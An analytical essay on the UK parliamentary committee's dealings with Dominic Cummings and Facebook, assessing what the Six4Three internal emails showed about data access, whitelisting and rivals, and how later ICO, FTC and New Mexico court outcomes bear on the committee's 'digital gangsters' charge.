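Kennon saw the seizure as an example of Parliament's powers working in practice, but feared it might weaken the case for them in the long term. "It does not feel like a good precedent", he wrote. He also mentioned Lord Hain, who had recently used his freedom of speech in the Lords to name a businessman protected by an English injunction. Presumably Kennon worried that if parliamentarians kept using privilege to get round the courts, fewer people would be willing to defend it. He noted that no MP would want to explain to a judge why a piece of evidence was essential to an inquiry.

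### Dominic Cummings and the lack of a penalty

The committee had already learned that it could do little to a witness who refused to appear. In spring 2018 it invited Cummings to answer other witnesses' claims about Vote Leave and AggregateIQ, and then ordered him to attend, but he did not. On 7 June the whole House ordered him to agree by 11 June to a date for his appearance. He ignored that order too, and on 28 June the House referred him to the Committee of Privileges.

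The Electoral Commission was investigating Vote Leave at the time, and one MP suggested in the April 2019 debate that it was reasonable for Cummings to wait until the investigation had finished. Collins replied that the committee had dealt with this problem before, by agreeing not to ask Arron Banks about matters under investigation. It had ordered Nix to appear on the same day as Cummings, and Nix came, although he was in more legal trouble. Cummings had also asked for a specially formed committee whose members would swear an oath before questioning him, conditions that had nothing to do with the investigation.

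The Committee of Privileges found Dominic Cummings in contempt twice, for disobeying Collins's committee and then the House. The Herald reported that the Committee of Privileges decided against recommending prison and said the case raised further questions about whether the House could enforce its powers. The House admonished him, which is a formal rebuke. In the April debate, Collins said the finding should count against Cummings if anyone considered him for a government post, and that he was sure it would. Boris Johnson made Cummings his chief adviser that July.

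Cummings later gave evidence to a different committee for about eight hours, which suggests that he objected to Collins's inquiry rather than to select committees in general. It also means that a witness was able to choose which committee he appeared before, and Parliament did no more than admonish him.

### The proposal for a criminal offence

Collins responded to the Cummings finding by calling for statutory powers. The Committee of Privileges had been considering the subject since 2016, and in May 2021 it published proposals to make it a crime to defy a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse. Under its draft bill the Speaker would certify that the House had followed the proper steps, and a court could impose up to two years in prison.

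That November, Collins testified that the Cummings case had shown him that "there is ultimately very little that you can do" about a private citizen who refuses to come (Q209). He wanted the offence to be contempt of Parliament rather than non-attendance, so that the whole House would decide whether a committee's request had been reasonable (Q216). He also warned that reluctant witnesses would offer to talk in private, which could make it harder to show they were in contempt (Q224).

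Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, told the same hearing that only a statute could solve the problem, because Parliament could not revive "some medieval process" and start locking people up (Q180). But he warned that a reluctant witness who became a defendant would have to be given a fair trial, and might argue that he stayed away because MPs bully witnesses. Judges and juries would then be examining how Parliament conducts its business, which the Bill of Rights of 1689 is supposed to prevent (Q187).

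Sir Robert Neill, the chair of the Justice Committee, supported legislation on balance but had similar worries. He suggested that Cummings might have told a court that the summons was a political attempt to discredit him (Q213). Neill also disliked treating the Speaker's certificate as conclusive proof, since a defendant should be able to contest every part of the case. A jury might also acquit, which would embarrass the House more than an ignored summons would.

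Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House, was the most sceptical. He called two years in prison "entirely disproportionate" to missing a hearing (Q237) and asked whether the problem went beyond a few famous cases. He suggested that uncertainty about Parliament's powers might encourage witnesses to come, because nobody could be sure that the powers did not work (Q243). The committee got Kramer's documents in roughly this way. Hickman and Balfour-Lynn objected to this uncertainty because people ought to be able to find out what the law requires before they decide whether to obey it.

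The offence would have made the most difference to witnesses like Cummings, who lived in Britain and had no other reason to obey. It might also have helped Kramer, who could have pointed the Californian court to a clear legal duty. It would have had little effect on Zuckerberg while he stayed out of the country.

UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts*, the official list of the inquiry's publications, lists a further report in June 2022 on responses to the proposals and a government reply that October. The inquiry closed on 30 May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. MPs had still not passed a law creating the offence.

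## What the Facebook documents showed and whether they support the "digital gangsters" charge

The papers Kramer gave Collins were internal Facebook emails, memos and slides from 2011 to 2015. In its lawsuit, Six4Three alleged that Facebook had attracted developers with users' data, demanded money from the successful ones and cut off any that grew too big. Six4Three's lawyers picked out papers that seemed to support this, and Kramer copied the files with promising names. The committee then chose which of these to publish, and Collins wrote a covering note.

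Facebook did not deny that its staff had written the emails, so they are good evidence of what a particular person proposed on a particular day, but much weaker evidence of what the company decided afterwards. Nobody had tried to pick a representative sample either. According to bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove*, Facebook complained that the set "by design, tells only one side of the story". Collins had already run into this problem at the joint hearing on 27 November, when he cited a Facebook engineer's 2014 warning that computers with Russian addresses were pulling huge amounts of data through the API. Facebook answered that its engineers had investigated further and found no evidence of Russian activity.

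### Charging developers for data

In 2012 Facebook took a cut of payments made in games and apps on desktop computers, but this did not work on phones. On 7 October Zuckerberg suggested a replacement to colleagues (Exhibit 170). Developers could use the Facebook login and post to Facebook for free, but reading data, including data about friends, would cost perhaps $0.10 per user a year. They could offset the fee by buying adverts or using Facebook's payment system. If each dollar of advertising had earned a dollar of credit, an app with a million users would have owed $100,000 a year, or $40,000 after buying $60,000 of adverts.

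Within six weeks Zuckerberg had moved away from this. On 19 November he told senior executives he was leaning towards giving apps access, "for no charge", to those of a user's friends who also used the app, although he still expected heavy users of the API to pay (Exhibit 48). In his post of 5 December 2018 he said Facebook had considered charging developers and decided against it. The committee quoted no evidence that any developer ever paid the fee.

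The 2012 emails are more damaging on other points. On 27 October Zuckerberg wrote, "I think we leak info to developers", but could not think of a case where data had passed between developers and "caused a real issue for us" (Exhibit 38). Kogan passed data to SCL less than two years later. In the same email Zuckerberg discussed "locking down" friends' data and doubted that Facebook could make developers pay without limiting something they wanted. In his 2018 post he presented the 2014 restrictions as a way to stop "abusive apps". That may have been one reason, but he had been considering the commercial reasons since 2012.

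The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee seems to have misread one line of the November email. Zuckerberg wanted a new paid feature tied to "pulling non-app friends out of friends.get", the request that apps used to fetch a user's friends. The committee thought this gave developers priority access to people who had not granted permission. The phrase more likely meant that apps could no longer fetch those people, which is roughly the change Facebook made in 2014.

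By September 2013 staff were discussing a firmer link between access to data and advertising. Konstantinos Papamiltiadis, who managed relations with developers, described slides for a talk the next day in an email (Exhibit 79). Facebook would revoke certain permissions from apps that did not advertise and tell the others to spend "$250k a year to maintain access to the data". They would spend the money on "Neko", Facebook's internal name for adverts that prompted people to install an app on their phones. The committee concluded that the link was "set in stone" by that autumn. That conclusion goes further than the email, which describes a plan but does not show that Facebook carried it out.

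Facebook replied that it had obviously not gone ahead with making developers buy adverts, because its platform had stayed free. But a company can keep a platform free and still favour advertisers when it grants exceptions. In August 2013, when staff were discussing special access for the Royal Bank of Canada, one asked whether a budget was tied to the project. A colleague answered that it would be "one of the biggest neko campaigns ever run in Canada" (Exhibit 83). He also said that someone had already approved the access, so the emails do not prove that the bank bought it.

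Zuckerberg said "we've never sold anyone's data", which the committee called "simply untrue". The disagreement is partly about the word "sold". None of the emails the committee quoted records Facebook handing over a dataset for cash, but they do show staff treating access as something to trade. In March 2015 Papamiltiadis was negotiating with Tinder, the dating app, over the name "Moments", which Tinder had protected and Facebook wanted for a photo app. He pointed to two new APIs Facebook had built for Tinder and wrote that Facebook had delivered value "far greater than this trademark" (Exhibit 97). Zuckerberg's denial is defensible if "sold" means exchanged for cash, but most users would probably have taken it to rule out more than cash sales.

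### The practices Facebook carried out

Facebook did whitelist apps, and staff put the number at 5,200 in November 2013 (Exhibit 100). This is not the number of companies that kept access to friends' data after Facebook closed it to others, because Facebook did not announce that change until April 2014 and its standard whitelisting agreement also covered features such as photo upload and messaging.

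Three sets of emails from February and March 2015 are more useful. Netflix expected to receive "all friends, not just connected friends" (Exhibit 92). Lyft had access to mutual friends (Exhibit 87). Facebook offered Airbnb a "Hashed Friends API", which presumably supplied scrambled identifiers (Exhibit 91). The committee wrote that whitelisted companies kept "full access to friends' data", but these emails concern lists of friends, whereas Kogan's app had also taken birth dates, cities and likes. Facebook defended the practice on similar grounds, but friends who had never installed these apps had no say in it.

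Facebook also adopted reciprocity, a rule that an app taking a certain kind of data from Facebook had to let its users send the same kind back. Zuckerberg explained that other companies' sharing apps might benefit everyone else but were "not good for us unless people also share back" (Exhibit 48). Facebook pointed out that it had added a reciprocity clause to its published policies in 2013, so developers could read the rule. The emails also describe sharing back as optional for the user. The committee's complaint that people did not understand how much data moved between the companies is reasonable, but these emails are not evidence either way.

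The Android emails date from February 2015, when Facebook planned to collect records of users' calls and texts, partly to improve its friend suggestions. Michael LeBeau, a product manager, called this "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective" (Exhibit 172). The committee accused Facebook of planning to make the feature as hard as possible to notice. LeBeau's email alone does not support this, since he expected both an Android permission request and an opt-in screen. But his colleague Yul Kwon wrote in the same exchange that the team was exploring an upgrade that would not trigger the Android request. Facebook launched the feature and maintained that it collected logs only from people who had opted in.

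Onavo was an Israeli company whose app promised to protect people's data when they went online. The app also recorded which other apps they used and how often, and Facebook used these figures to watch its competitors. The committee published slides from April 2013 comparing apps such as Vine and Twitter. Facebook did not buy Onavo until that October, so it was evidently using the company's data before it owned it. Facebook claimed that it had always been clear about what Onavo collected, but the disclosure the committee found was behind a "Read More" button. In 2023 an Australian court ordered two Meta subsidiaries to pay A$20 million for misleading Onavo's users about this. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

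The exchange about Vine is the clearest case of a decision that Facebook carried out. Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos, on 24 January 2013. The same day, Justin Osofsky, a Facebook executive, proposed shutting off Vine's access to the friends API, which let new users find their Facebook friends on the app. Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it" (Exhibit 44). Facebook later called the policy behind the decision "out of date". The committee wrote that losing access "inevitably" led to the failure of such apps. That is too strong for Vine, which Twitter kept going for almost four more years.

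Vine was a direct rival, but Facebook staff sometimes defined competition much more broadly. When they sorted more than 40,000 apps by their value to the company, Sam Lessin, another executive, wanted to cut off every lifestyle app "because we are ultimately competitive with all of them" (Exhibit 75). This undermines Zuckerberg's account that the clean-up targeted "sketchy" apps, although Lessin's email alone does not show that Facebook cut off every lifestyle app.

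### Whether users had consented

Much of the privacy argument depended on Facebook's 2011 settlement with the FTC. The FTC had complained that apps could receive information that their users' friends had restricted to "Friends Only". Facebook agreed to get users' consent before sharing their data with third parties, and to submit to independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. Yet apps could still collect friends' data in 2014, and Kogan's app did so that year.

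Richard Allan defended this to the committee on 27 November 2018. He said Facebook believed its controls "constituted consent and permission", but conceded that "others would contest that" (Q4178). He also said that Zuckerberg and "all of us" had known that apps still had this access (Q4184). The committee treated this as an important admission and agreed with those who would call it deceit. But Facebook had offered the access openly to developers, so it was unsurprising that its executives knew about it, and the important question was whether users did.

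Ashkan Soltani, who had worked on the FTC's investigation and later became its chief technologist, disputed Allan's evidence. He said that before 2012 the privacy settings did not apply to apps, and that after Facebook added controls, whitelisted apps could still get around them (Q4327, Q4343). He believed that Facebook had broken the settlement (Q4340). Soltani knew the case well, but he was both a witness in this dispute and an adviser to the committee on the paragraphs of its report that dealt with the FTC.

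In its final report, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee said the ICO had told it that three senior Facebook managers exchanged emails about GSR's misuse of data in 2015, before the *Guardian* article that December. The committee agreed to keep the managers' names confidential. It said that if Zuckerberg did not learn of the problem until 2018, as Facebook maintained, the failure to tell him was a "profound failure of governance".

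### Paragraph 139

In paragraph 139 of its final report, the committee asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, to investigate Facebook. It ended the paragraph by writing that companies like Facebook should not be allowed to behave like "digital gangsters" who consider themselves "ahead of and beyond the law". The wording is the whole committee's, not Collins's alone. Allan had been asked whether Facebook might have broken the American racketeering law, which Congress passed to fight organised crime. He answered that his colleagues were people "who want to build a successful business" (Q4213).

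Three paragraphs earlier the members had made a more serious accusation, that Facebook "intentionally and knowingly violated both data privacy and anti-competition laws". A select committee cannot decide this. Facebook was not a defendant with a right to call witnesses or produce the rest of its emails, and the paragraph does not say which laws the company broke. To show that someone knowingly broke a law, you also need evidence of what they thought the law required. The emails the committee quoted are mostly about revenue, rivals and bad publicity, so they support a charge of ruthlessness towards competitors much better than one of deliberate lawbreaking.

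In response to the report, Karim Palant, Facebook's UK public policy manager, said the company had answered more than 700 of the committee's questions, was open to "meaningful regulation" and was not the same company as a year earlier.

The committee wanted an independent regulator, funded by a levy on technology companies, to enforce a compulsory code of ethics. The regulator could demand information from the companies, inspect their algorithms and take them to court, where they might face large fines. The code would have dealt mainly with harmful content, although the Six4Three documents were about data and competition. Parliament gave Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, a version of this role in the Online Safety Act 2023.

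### Later findings on privacy

The ICO had already fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the most the old data protection law allowed. Facebook earned about that much every five minutes in the last quarter of that year. It appealed, arguing that the ICO had no evidence that Kogan had passed on British users' data. Denham told the committee that this missed the point, because the ICO had fined Facebook for letting apps take people's information without informed consent and then failing to keep it safe (Q4284). A year later Facebook dropped the appeal and paid without admitting liability. The ICO could not have relied on the Six4Three documents, because it imposed the fine almost a month before Kramer handed them over.

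The FTC's case was closer to the committee's. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken the earlier settlement. The FTC alleged that when people limited their posts to friends, those friends' apps could still access the posts unless the users found a separate setting. It also alleged that dozens of whitelisted developers kept access to friends' data after Facebook cut off others, some of them until June 2018, and that Facebook was more lenient with rule-breaking apps that made it money. The case strongly supports the committee's view that Facebook had violated the settlement, although Facebook again admitted nothing and no court tried the allegations.

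It is hard to tell how much the published documents contributed to the FTC's case. The committee noted that the FTC could use them, and they cover some of the same practices. But the FTC had opened its investigation in March 2018, eight months before the committee had the documents, and could order Facebook to produce its emails.

In September 2026, a New Mexico jury considered Facebook's statements about privacy. Forty-eight other states had settled with Meta that August for $18 billion, in a deal that also covered child safety. Ramirez (2026) reported in *Opening statements underway in New Mexico vs. Facebook lawsuit* that the state planned to show video depositions of Zuckerberg and his former deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. New Mexico was therefore able to question Zuckerberg under oath, which the committee never managed to do.

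A former Facebook employee also told the jurors about the investigation of other apps that the company began after the scandal. According to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*, the witness testified that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened the investigation. Facebook's lawyers told the jury that the company had investigated suspicious apps and did not sell user information. Schuettler (2026) reported in *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico* that one of the lawyers asked the jurors how many other Cambridge Analyticas they had heard about.

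The jury found against Meta. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported 26 wilful lies, on subjects that included hate speech and misinformation as well as privacy and the app investigation. On some counts the jurors treated each of the state's 2.1 million residents as a separate violation, which brought the total to more than 43 million. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $580 per violation, compared with a legal maximum of $5,000.

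Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion. Its lawyers objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them, and that the law did not protect people who were not using Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). These seem serious grounds for reducing the sum, since it was calculated by multiplying by the state's whole population. Meta told ABC News that it would appeal, and called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech".

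The verdict supports the committee's charge that Facebook misled people about control of their data, and the finding that Facebook acted wilfully goes further than anything the ICO or the FTC had established. But the jurors were judging what Facebook told the public and did not have to decide whether it traded data for advertising. Press accounts of the trial do not mention the Six4Three documents.

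### Later findings on competition

The competition charge has fared much worse in court. The CMA studied the online advertising market, as the committee had asked, and concluded in 2020 that Facebook had significant market power, which is not illegal in itself.

That December the FTC sued Facebook for illegally maintaining a monopoly, and cited its treatment of Vine. In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg ruled that a general policy of refusing to connect with competitors' apps was lawful. He accepted that cutting off particular rivals might have broken the law, but Facebook had done this in 2013, too long ago for the FTC to get the injunction it wanted. So no court has decided whether "Yup, go for it" approved an illegal act.

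The rest of the FTC's case concerned Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Boasberg ruled for Meta, because the FTC had not proved that the company still had a monopoly now that it competed with TikTok and YouTube. He was judging the market in 2025, so the ruling does not show that Facebook lacked a monopoly when Zuckerberg wrote the emails. The FTC appealed in January 2026.
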